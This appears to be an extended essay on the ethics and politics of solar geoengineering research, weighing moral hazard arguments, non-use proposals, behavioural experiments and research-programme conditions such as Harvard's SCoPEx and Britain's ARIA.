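Clark reconstructs this argument as a charge of inconsistency and concludes that Horton and Keith aren't inconsistent here. They can answer the charge by pointing to their "virtual by-product", since self-interested countries could help the poor without putting them first. The selfish government in the table does this: it refuses to build sea walls abroad but gives poor countries a gain of 5 through injection.

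Hourdequin quotes the passage about by-products. The answer it gives leaves a gap between what Horton and Keith assume and the obligation they claim, which is to do the research "in the interest of developing countries". Poor countries may welcome a by-product, but they can't rely on it, and they would have no say if the rich changed their minds about how much cooling they wanted.

Clark thinks critics do better to ask why such countries would keep cutting emissions once they had injection. In the table, poor countries gain 5 from injection but lose the 10 they would have gained from the further cuts. Horton and Keith's conclusion would still hold if the selfish government would never have made those cuts, or if injection protected poor countries better than it does in the table. But they can't assume that mitigation will continue as before.

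Hourdequin's main objection is that Horton and Keith are paternalistic, because they propose to act for the benefit of poor people without citing any consultation with them. This objection doesn't depend on predictions. A doctor who operates without asking can wrong a patient even if the operation cures them. Hourdequin thinks everyone the technique would affect should have a say in whether and how scientists research it, and that this discussion should start now, before the research expands.

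This is a serious objection to leaving the decision to a few experts in rich countries. It supports a ban only if the people affected want one. If the same experts stopped the research without asking anybody, they would also be deciding on behalf of the poor.

### The call for a non-use agreement

In January 2022 a group of academics published an article and an open letter calling on governments to agree not to develop or use solar geoengineering. They argued that "the current world order seems unfit" to agree on fair and effective control of the technique, and that decarbonising the world's economies was feasible if people took the right steps.

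Clark finds these claims hard to combine. If the world's institutions can't control injection fairly, Clark asks, why think they can transform the energy system in a few decades? And if they could do that, why couldn't they also use injection responsibly to supplement the transition?

One possible answer is that decarbonisation requires less agreement between countries than governing injection fairly does. A country can close its coal plants without anyone else's permission, and every closure helps. But the world can have only one average temperature at a time, so governing injection fairly would require countries with conflicting interests to agree on how much to cool, and to keep agreeing for decades. This explains why somebody might be more hopeful about decarbonisation, but it doesn't show that decarbonisation will happen quickly enough, because "feasible" means only that governments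 could do it.

Supporters can also answer that research itself would make governments behave worse. If climate change did less visible damage, voters would care less about emissions, and politicians would have less reason to cut them. Clark finds this plausible but not established. Some studies suggest that learning about injection makes people more committed to mitigation, and reducing disaster damage might free money and workers for the energy transition.

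Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* offers Britain in the 2010s as a counterexample. In 2009 the Royal Society had recommended spending £100 million on research, and the government funded three projects. One might have expected the Conservatives then in power to prefer an engineering solution to regulation, so Britain seemed a likely country to use research as an excuse for not cutting emissions. But three projects didn't produce anything that a minister could have relied on. The example is evidence against the claim that any research at all will derail mitigation, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after a programme that made injection usable.

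The supporters' best answer is to give up their optimism about mitigation. They can accept that governments will cut emissions too slowly without the research, but argue that governments would cut them even more slowly with it, and that this would be worse despite the cooling. That position passes the consistency test, and Clark thinks it frames the choice correctly. But supporters would then have to defend the comparison, and couldn't rely on the possibility of a rapid transition.

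They also need a realistic account of how a non-use agreement would work, since governments that can't control injection together may also fail to give it up together. Countries could meet several of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign's demands alone, by refusing public funds for developing the technology, banning outdoor experiments and granting no patents. A few large funders could slow the field considerably this way, even without a treaty, but they couldn't stop a determined government that refused to join.

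### The campaign in 2026

The campaign is still calling for an international agreement, but political interest in the technology has grown. In *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, Hiar (2026) reports that, according to two former government insiders, policymakers in the United States and the European Union are considering it but won't yet say so publicly. One of the insiders, the former UN official Cynthia Scharf, said that mainstream environmental groups and leading figures in climate policy had helped make the technology more acceptable by openly calling for research.

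Supporters of non-use have responded with a legal argument. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) describes an article in which Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, Aarti Gupta and others argue that international law ordinarily restrains a risky activity until there is evidence that the risks are acceptable. They say nobody could get that evidence safely for solar geoengineering, because any programme able to provide it would impose the risks it was supposed to assess. They would therefore rule out development, outdoor experiments and deployment, but leave ordinary atmospheric and climate research unrestricted.

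Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues criticise a working paper that UNEP published in May 2026. UNEP found that solar geoengineering isn't currently a viable response to climate change, but presented further research under globally coordinated oversight as prudent. They think UNEP's position reflects several common mistakes, such as treating political problems as gaps in knowledge, and offering people a part in governing research instead of the power to decide whether it happens. Hourdequin would surely agree with the last point.

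Much of this argument doesn't depend on predicting misuse, so Clark's charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to that part. Even a well-meaning world government would have to worry about an experiment whose full effects it could discover only by carrying it out. Whether small experiments would teach us enough depends on what we want to know. Reflective estimates that tests short of deployment could remove much of the uncertainty about how well injection cools the planet. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist who co-wrote the article, is concerned with the effects on the whole climate system and on ecosystems, which he says only full-scale deployment could reveal.

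The article is less convincing about what to do if warming goes well beyond 1.5°C. It points out that a large overshoot would be a failure to meet the Paris Agreement's goal, with or without injection. This is right, but people will still need to know what to do once governments have failed. Warming without injection has risks too, and a principle of avoiding serious risks doesn't settle which of the two to prefer.

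Gupta thinks the failure in Antalya should make people even more wary of arguments that use overshoot to promote solar geoengineering. Supporters of research conclude instead that slow mitigation makes a way of cooling the planet more necessary. They may both be partly right, because bad news about mitigation makes responsible use more valuable but can also make it less likely.

### Assuming that the powerful pursue their own interests

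To make progress, the two sides need a shared assumption about how governments will behave. Clark proposes "Noncompliance of the Powerful", the assumption that people with power will go on serving their own interests as they see them.

Whether researchers should go ahead depends partly on how governments would act. In the dam example, the builders should work harder if the others merely drink coffee, but perhaps not if the others steal the materials. Governments that cut emissions too slowly whatever scientists do are like the coffee drinkers, and researchers may be right to try to make up for them. Governments that would use the research to justify further delay are more like the thieves, because the researchers' own work would help them do harm.

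Budolfson instead assumes that nations serve only their current citizens, which leads to different predictions. Budolfson calls this assumption the "Realist Feasibility Constraint" because, under it, any climate policy that would require a nation to act otherwise is infeasible. Clark compares relying on it to planning the dam around the self-interest of five people who in fact make all their decisions with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

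Suppose faster emission cuts would benefit most of a country's citizens by cleaning the air, but would drive away the governing party's largest donors. Budolfson's constraint doesn't rule the cuts out, but under Clark's assumption they probably won't happen if the party's leaders care more about the donors. Clark cites research by Martin Gilens that found American policies supported by ordinary citizens usually fail unless wealthy people support them too.

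The assumption allows for change, since powerful people can be wrong about their interests, come to see them differently, or be replaced. An insurance company that loses billions to storms may start lobbying for faster emissions cuts. But this flexibility also makes the assumption hard to test, because almost anything a politician does could serve what they see as their interests. To make a useful prediction, we need independent evidence about who has influence and what they want.

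Clark leaves much of this work to social scientists. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) contributes to it with four scenarios set in 2036, which explore the political, commercial and geopolitical conditions in which governments might have to decide about aerosol injection. Scenarios can show that a plan works only if everyone behaves well, but not how likely each future is.

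### Comparing misuse with no research

Clark describes two futures, one with slow mitigation and no research, and the other with misused research and even slower mitigation. Both contain wrongdoing, since even in the first, fossil fuel interests promote false solutions such as natural gas, and adaptation favours the rich. To win the argument, critics therefore have to show that the second future would be worse, not just that it contains more wrongdoing.

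A simple example makes this clearer. Suppose mitigation will be slow whatever scientists do, and give the possible outcomes these invented values:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| No research | −50 |
| Research, and governments use injection as a supplement to mitigation | −30 |
| Research, and governments use injection as an excuse for delay | −60 |

If *p* is the chance that governments use injection as a supplement, the expected value of research is:

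−30*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 60

This is better than −50 if *p* is more than one-third. So research could be worth doing even if governments were more likely than not to misuse it.

Now suppose that injection used as an excuse would still prevent a good deal of suffering, so that this outcome is worth −45 instead of −60. Research is then better than no research even if misuse is certain, because −45 is better than −50. So people who agree about how governments would behave may still disagree about whether to do the research, only because they disagree about how bad the results would be.

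With the original values and *p* at 40%, research is worth −48, slightly better than doing nothing. If a climate conference then collapses, and this only makes a future without research look worse, say −55, the case for research becomes stronger. But if the collapse also convinces us that governments are less trustworthy than we thought, so that *p* falls to 10%, research is worth −57 and scientists should hold back. Gupta could therefore be right that a failure to cut emissions counts against the research, even though it also makes the warming worse.

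Giving up research might not prevent deployment either. A frightened government could inject aerosols without knowing much about the effects. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this if scientists do no research, and that it would be worth −80. The value of no research falls from −50 to:

0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × (−80) = −56

Research would then be better if the chance of supplementary use were above about 13%. Critics who fear lock-in could reply that research makes a hasty decision more likely, in which case the −60 for misuse should be lower too.

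A single total also may not show who suffers. If the −50 for no research is made up of −18 for rich countries and −32 for poor ones, and the −45 for misuse is made up of −5 and −40, misuse is better in total only because rich countries gain more than poor countries lose. If harm to poor countries counts double, because they did little to cause the problem and have less to protect themselves with, no research comes to −82 and misuse to −85. The research would then be wrong if misuse were certain, even though it would reduce the total harm.

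## Evidence on how people respond to geoengineering, and the design of research programmes

All of these calculations depend on how people would respond to the research. No government has yet had a usable way of dimming the sun, so social scientists study responses through games and surveys. They have found little sign that learning about solar geoengineering makes ordinary people less willing to cut emissions. But critics worry more about ministers and oil companies, and these methods provide weaker evidence of how they would respond.

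### How ordinary people respond

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, had people play a social dilemma, a game in which the group does best if everyone contributes but each player does better by leaving it to the others. Contributions paid for mitigation. The researchers varied how well solar geoengineering would reduce climate damage and how certain its effects were. Adding geoengineering to the game generally made players co-operate more on mitigation. This overall tendency may not hold for a technique that works very well and very reliably, which would give players the most reason to contribute less.

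An earlier paper by Cherry et al. explains why games may reveal things that surveys miss. People answer surveys alone, but climate policy depends on what people expect of one another. If you expect someone else to start geoengineering without asking you, your best response may be to cut emissions more, or less. In that experiment, average investment in mitigation rose when players could deploy geoengineering. Perhaps they invested more to make it less likely that somebody would use a technique they disliked. If so, we shouldn't expect the same response from a government that likes the technique.

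Surveys have mostly found that telling people about geoengineering does not change their support for cutting emissions. In April 2024, researchers surveyed 2,509 Americans online. Participants read a short, balanced description of aerosol injection, a message about the importance of cutting emissions, both, or neither. Everyone then rated eight policies, such as a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. The description made no clear difference to average support. People who read both messages were 0.053 standard deviations more supportive than people who read neither. This is roughly the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles, and it could easily be due to chance.

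The description did change some beliefs. People who read it were more likely to think that, without emission cuts, the world might have to use unproven technologies with harmful consequences (by 0.195 standard deviations). They were less likely to think that technology could solve the problem without large cuts (by 0.144 standard deviations). Hearing that scientists are seriously considering putting sulphuric acid in the sky may make climate change seem more alarming.

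These people only gave opinions, just after reading a few sentences, and they were younger and better educated than Americans in general. In a 2024 experiment, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested behaviour, with money at stake, in a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. Information about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on what people chose or said they supported. Another experiment, on Facebook with about 340,000 people, used appeals for an American environmental charity. Mentioning geoengineering made little or no difference to support for the charity, except when the appeals used extreme messengers or framings.

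Raimi and colleagues found an important exception in 2019. Americans could become less supportive of emission cuts after reading a very optimistic account of aerosol injection, which suggested that little else would be necessary. A more moderate account had no such effect. A politician looking for an excuse not to cut emissions would presumably choose the optimistic one. Surveys that use balanced descriptions are therefore evidence about how the public responds to careful scientists, while critics worry about how it responds to overly optimistic accounts.

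### A game with citizens and policymakers

In *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) describe a game that they first published in 2022. It tests whether citizens contribute less to preventing a disaster when a policymaker uses geoengineering, and whether policymakers expect them to.

The researchers recruited players through a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each group had four citizens, with 100 tokens each, and one policymaker, with 60. A token was worth a cent. A disaster would wipe out everyone's tokens unless the citizens together contributed 160, or 40 each on average. The policymaker couldn't contribute but could use geoengineering, which cost nothing, couldn't backfire and, if it worked, prevented the disaster by itself.

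The computer set the chance that geoengineering would work at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and showed the figure only to the policymaker. The citizens knew the five possibilities. They then learned whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, but not whether it had worked, and each decided how much to contribute.

A citizen who expected the others to contribute their share did best by contributing too. Contributing 40 tokens left 60 for certain, while a citizen who contributed nothing kept 100 only if geoengineering worked. If the policymaker used geoengineering regardless of its chance of success, it would work half the time, so contributing nothing would leave 50 tokens on average.

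The citizens contributed the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering, but many policymakers behaved as though they expected contributions to fall. When geoengineering had a 90% chance of working, 99% of policymakers used it. When it had a 10% chance, only 39% did, although in this game it couldn't do harm unless the citizens responded badly.

The citizens might have known too much to become complacent, so in a second experiment Andrews and colleagues told only half of them what the possible chances were. They also added a control group that faced the disaster without hearing about geoengineering. Citizens contributed about 50 tokens in every condition, which was more than their share. They gave slightly less when the game included geoengineering, but Andrews and colleagues suspect the difference is too small to mean much.

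### The cost of wrongly expecting the worst

Andrews and colleagues conclude that needless worry about the public could hold back a useful technology. How much the policymakers' mistake costs depends on how likely the citizens are to pay enough anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 80%, and that a policymaker fears it would fall to 40% if she used geoengineering. The group's chances of avoiding the disaster are then:

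| Chance that geoengineering works | Withheld | Used, and citizens contribute as before | Used, and contributions fall as feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 46% |
| 30% | 80% | 86% | 58% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 70% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| 90% | 80% | 98% | 94% |

In the top row, a policymaker reduces the group's chances by 2 percentage points if she wrongly distrusts the citizens and by 34 if she wrongly trusts them. She should therefore withhold geoengineering if she thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that contributions would fall this far. So the 61% of policymakers who withheld it were wrong to expect less from the citizens, but not necessarily unreasonable. In the bottom two rows, she should use it even if her fears are correct.

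More generally, if *c* is the chance that the citizens would pay enough anyway and *p* is the chance that geoengineering would work, wrongly withholding it reduces the group's chances by *p*(1 − *c*). The mistake therefore does the most harm when the citizens are unlikely to pay enough. If they had only a 30% chance of doing so, withholding a technique with a 50% chance of working would lower the group's chances by 35 percentage points.

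The surer a researcher is that governments will cut emissions too slowly in any case, the greater the loss may be if she wrongly predicts that her work would make them cut even less. But aerosol injection can itself be harmful, so wrongly trusting governments would also do more harm than wrongly trusting the citizens does in the game.

Policymakers who distrust citizens could even bring about the behaviour they expect. If policymakers used geoengineering only when its chance of working was at least 50%, citizens who saw them use it could infer that its chance of working was 70% on average. Keeping their tokens would then be worth 70, more than the 60 they would have left after contributing. The players gave no sign of reasoning like this, but people who had watched their government for years might do so.

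### From players to governments and firms

In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, an online discussion of the survey of 2,509 Americans, Olaf Corry (2025) disputes the survey researchers' inference that concerns about moral hazard shouldn't discourage research. He calls it "a huge leap" and objects that it assumes public opinion is a key factor in whether research deters mitigation.

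This objection is strong because an oil company can cite geoengineering when lobbying against a carbon tax whether or not voters like it. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* treats it as certain that vested interests will use the technique as another reason to do too little. If Gilens is right that American policies rarely succeed without support from the wealthy, steady public support may not be enough to protect emission cuts.

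Public opinion still has some influence, because a minister who relaxes an emissions target takes a bigger electoral risk if voters don't see aerosol injection as a substitute for cutting emissions. But she will act on what she thinks voters will accept, and the policymakers in the game misjudged the citizens. A minister who made the same mistake might weaken the target because she expected voters to be satisfied with geoengineering.

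The games are also a poor model of firms. Andrews and colleagues mention that some of their players deny climate change but play the same way as everyone else. This suggests that people respond to the incentives in the game whatever they believe about the real climate, so the results should apply best to people with similar incentives. In the game, everyone loses if the disaster happens, and preventing it costs each citizen about the same, but an oil company can lose most of its business if mitigation succeeds.

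Andrews and colleagues acknowledge a rival view, that climate policy is a conflict between those who gain from mitigation and those who lose from it. On this view, nations act when it benefits them, whether or not others do the same. If that is right, we can infer little about what governments would do from the players' willingness to co-operate.

Better evidence would come from organisations that already have something to gain by delaying. For example, many companies count on future carbon removal in their plans to reach net zero. Researchers could compare how fast similar companies cut emissions when they rely on removal to different degrees. The comparison would be imperfect because a company that was going to cut emissions slowly anyway has more reason to put removal in its plan.

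Researchers could also record the emission targets, energy budgets and lobbying positions of countries that are about to fund solar geoengineering research, along with those of similar countries that aren't, and do so again five years later. Internal documents would be more useful than speeches, because a minister who mentions injection in a speech may be defending a decision she made for other reasons. A memo that recommends a weaker target because injection will soon be available is direct evidence of mitigation obstruction. Such evidence would help people on both sides make arguments that meet Clark's test of accuracy.

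### Gambling, killing and going to work

Even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision if people use it to compare the wrong options. Philosophers call one version of this mistake the lumping problem, which arose as an objection to Jackson and Pargetter's actualism.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has three options. He can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and each option is worse than the one before. If he went to work, he would get something valuable done and kill nobody. If he gambled, he would also kill nobody. But if he didn't gamble, he would kill someone, and if he didn't go to work, he would kill someone. (These claims can all be true only if he is in fact going to kill someone.)

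Suppose going to work is worth 10, gambling 0 and killing −100. Jackson and Pargetter judge whether he ought to gamble by comparing gambling with what he would do otherwise, which is kill someone. Since 0 is better than −100, on their view he ought to gamble. This is hard to accept, because he could go to work. "Not gambling" covers both the best and the worst things he could do, and it is given the value of the worst because that is what he would do.

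Professor Procrastinate's case is different because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted it, which gives an actualist a reason to set the best outcome aside. Here nothing would go wrong if the man went to work, so even an actualist should want to tell him to go.

Jackson and Pargetter can reply that he also ought to go to work, because that is the right answer when we consider all three options. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* reports Ralph Wedgwood's objection that we should consider all the options even when asking about only one. On his view, we ought not to do an awful act if something better is available, even if we would otherwise do something worse.

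The post's conclusion that the dispute is mostly verbal is fair when people have all three options in mind, but less fair when a committee can vote only "yes" or "no", because the committee will act on its answer.

The question "Should there be research into solar geoengineering?" is often of this kind. In the earlier example, responsible use is worth +10 and misuse −20, so research is worthwhile only if the chance of responsible use is above two-thirds. If the chance is 60%, a full programme without conditions is worth −2. Suppose that without the programme a private company would develop the technique in secret, and that this would be worth −8.

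A supporter can be right that the programme is better than what would happen without it, while a critic is also right that it is worse than no research at all. Having no research may not be possible, though, because a funder who refuses to pay for the programme can't stop the company. Neither the supporter nor the critic has considered a programme with conditions, which might be better than all three of these outcomes.

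### Programmes between everything and nothing

Research programmes differ in what they can teach and in what they leave behind for someone to misuse:

| Design | What it could teach | What someone could misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling only | How different doses might affect temperature and rainfall | Optimistic forecasts, as an excuse for delay |
| Public funding with disclosure | Whatever the funder pays for, with the results and the researchers' interests in the open | Published results, which anyone can use |
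| Staged tests with stopping rules | How particles behave, then how well larger releases match the models | The results of every stage completed so far |
| Full programme without conditions | How to deploy the technique | A technique that is ready to use |

These designs can overlap. A publicly funded programme could begin with modelling, disclose its results and set rules for when to stop.

Modelling on its own can provide important warnings. In the master's thesis *Unpacking Solar Geoengineering Governance Challenges*, Rotiroti (2024) reports Babatunde Abiodun's finding that aerosol injection would weaken the West African monsoon and reduce rainfall over tropical Africa. A government could learn this without getting any closer to being able to inject aerosols. Rotiroti also reports a remark by another researcher, Lili Xia, that no existing aircraft can efficiently release aerosols at the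 ideal height of 20 to 25 kilometres. A programme could therefore study the effects of injection for years without designing such an aircraft. Politicians could still promise that the technique was coming, but premature deployment would be harder.

A staged programme has a further advantage, because its organisers can learn about governments as well as about particles. Suppose the first stage is modelling, and the programme goes on only if governments pass laws that keep their emission targets separate from any plans for injection. Governments that would use the results responsibly have an 80% chance of passing such laws, and governments that would misuse them have a 20% chance. If the first stage costs little and the programme otherwise stops with nothing gained or lost, its expected value is:

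0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

With the same governments, this programme is worth 3.2, while the full programme was worth −2. The laws are useful partly as evidence of how governments will act. Once they have passed the laws, the chance of responsible use rises from 60% to about 86%, well above two-thirds.

But this assumes that the programme really would stop. If it carried on without the laws, that would change its expected value by:

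0.6 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.8 × (−20) = −5.2

If *x* is the chance that someone would override the rule, the staged programme is worth 3.2 − 5.2*x*, which is positive only if *x* is less than about 62%. Supporters of a non-use agreement may well think the chance is higher.

Like Professor Procrastinate, scientists who promise to stop may not do so. By the end of the first stage they will have staff to pay, unfinished papers and a sincere belief that the next test matters. If stopping is up to them, a possibilist will count "start, then stop if the laws fail" as an option, and may tell them to start. An actualist will first ask whether they would stop. The actualist's question leads to a better design here because it gives the organisers a reason to give control of the second stage's funding to people who lose nothing by withholding it.

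### Harvard's cancelled experiment

Harvard's SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, would have released a small amount of material from a balloon about twelve miles up and studied how the particles behaved. Frank Keutsch and David Keith led the project. An independent advisory committee was to review the project's scientific merit, safety, legality and finances, and the team's engagement with the public.

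The team planned a first flight in 2021 from the Esrange Space Center in northern Sweden, to test the equipment without releasing any particles. Esrange is in the homeland of the Sámi people, and the Saami Council objected. The advisory committee recommended putting off the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the flight never took place. In June 2021 the Council asked Harvard to stop all its work on solar geoengineering, in a letter that 35 indigenous groups co-signed. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

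The review was a condition that clearly changed what the researchers did, since the committee could recommend delay and objections from people outside Harvard could affect the outcome. But the flight it delayed would have been physically harmless, and none of the committee's reviews gave a government any reason to use the results well or to keep cutting emissions.

The review didn't bind anyone else either. In 2022, while Harvard's balloon stayed on the ground, Make Sunsets carried out an unauthorised release. That doesn't show that Harvard should have gone ahead, but cancelling a careful experiment doesn't stop less careful groups from operating in the stratosphere.

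Risse (2023), in *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*, argues that Harvard should have told the Council it respectfully disagreed and then found another site. Risse also thinks the university should give indigenous thought a larger place in its teaching and decisions. People alive now are easily tempted to settle questions about the future in their own favour, because future generations can't argue back. Risse thinks the best available substitute for their objections is to listen to indigenous groups, who often see the environment very differently.

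Under this proposal, the Council could express its views but would have no veto. The Council itself objected that manipulating the climate contradicts its understanding of how to live in harmony with nature. This objection is separate from predicted misuse, because it would remain even if governments were guaranteed to use the results responsibly.

Risse addresses misuse by attaching a condition to support for research. Because their support can affect what other people do, supporters take on a duty to help ensure that nobody uses geoengineering to defeat emission cuts. This is reasonable to ask of scientists, but it makes the outcome depend on their courage. A scientist could sincerely accept the duty and still stay silent when a minister misrepresented her work.

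### ARIA's conditions

Britain's ARIA announced the projects in its Exploring Climate Cooling programme in 2025. It requires outdoor experiments to be small and short, with reversible effects. Researchers must publish an assessment of the environmental effects and consult local people before an experiment starts. An independent committee oversees the programme, and ARIA doesn't fund deployment.

These conditions do different things:

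| Condition | Whose conduct it could change | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Small, short and reversible tests | The researchers' | Nobody will use the results to do something larger and more dangerous |
| Assessment and consultation beforehand | The researchers', if objections can stop or alter a test | The funder will listen, if they can't |
| Independent oversight | The researchers' and ARIA's | Later funders will accept similar oversight |
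| No funding for deployment | ARIA's | Ministers won't find the money elsewhere |

These rules are sensible protections against harm from the experiments themselves, but they mostly rely on governments to behave well. A minister could use ARIA's results to justify missing an emissions target without breaking any of them.

Disclosure might do more. Andrews and colleagues tested something similar in a game about paying for a levee. Only the leader knew what the levee cost, and the leader could lie about it. In some groups, the leader would keep a quarter of anything citizens paid beyond the true cost, and the citizens knew this. When leaders claimed the highest possible cost, 32% of citizens believed those who had nothing to gain, and 20% believed those who could profit. In the first case 61% contributed their full share, compared with 51% in the second.

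So people do take some notice of who stands to gain. If funders published the patents, shares and consultancies of everyone who advised on injection, self-serving advice might influence voters and officials less. But the effect in the game was modest. A fifth of the citizens believed leaders who had a strong incentive to lie, and a minister who wants an excuse may not care whether the advice is self-serving.

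A condition affects a government directly only if the government would lose something by failing to meet it. Britain has legally binding limits on its emissions. Parliament could decide that public money for the later stages of geoengineering research would stop automatically if the country exceeded them. Ministers who wanted the technique would then have a reason to keep cutting emissions. A later parliament could repeal the rule, but it would have to do so publicly, and the repeal would be a sign to researchers that the government was becoming less trustworthy.

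This would work best on a government that wanted the research and couldn't easily get it elsewhere. It would have no effect on ministers who were happy to let the research lapse, or on a country that could read Britain's published results and build its own aircraft. Research funders worried about such a country would do better to ask which results would help that country most, and perhaps to leave the engineering until last.
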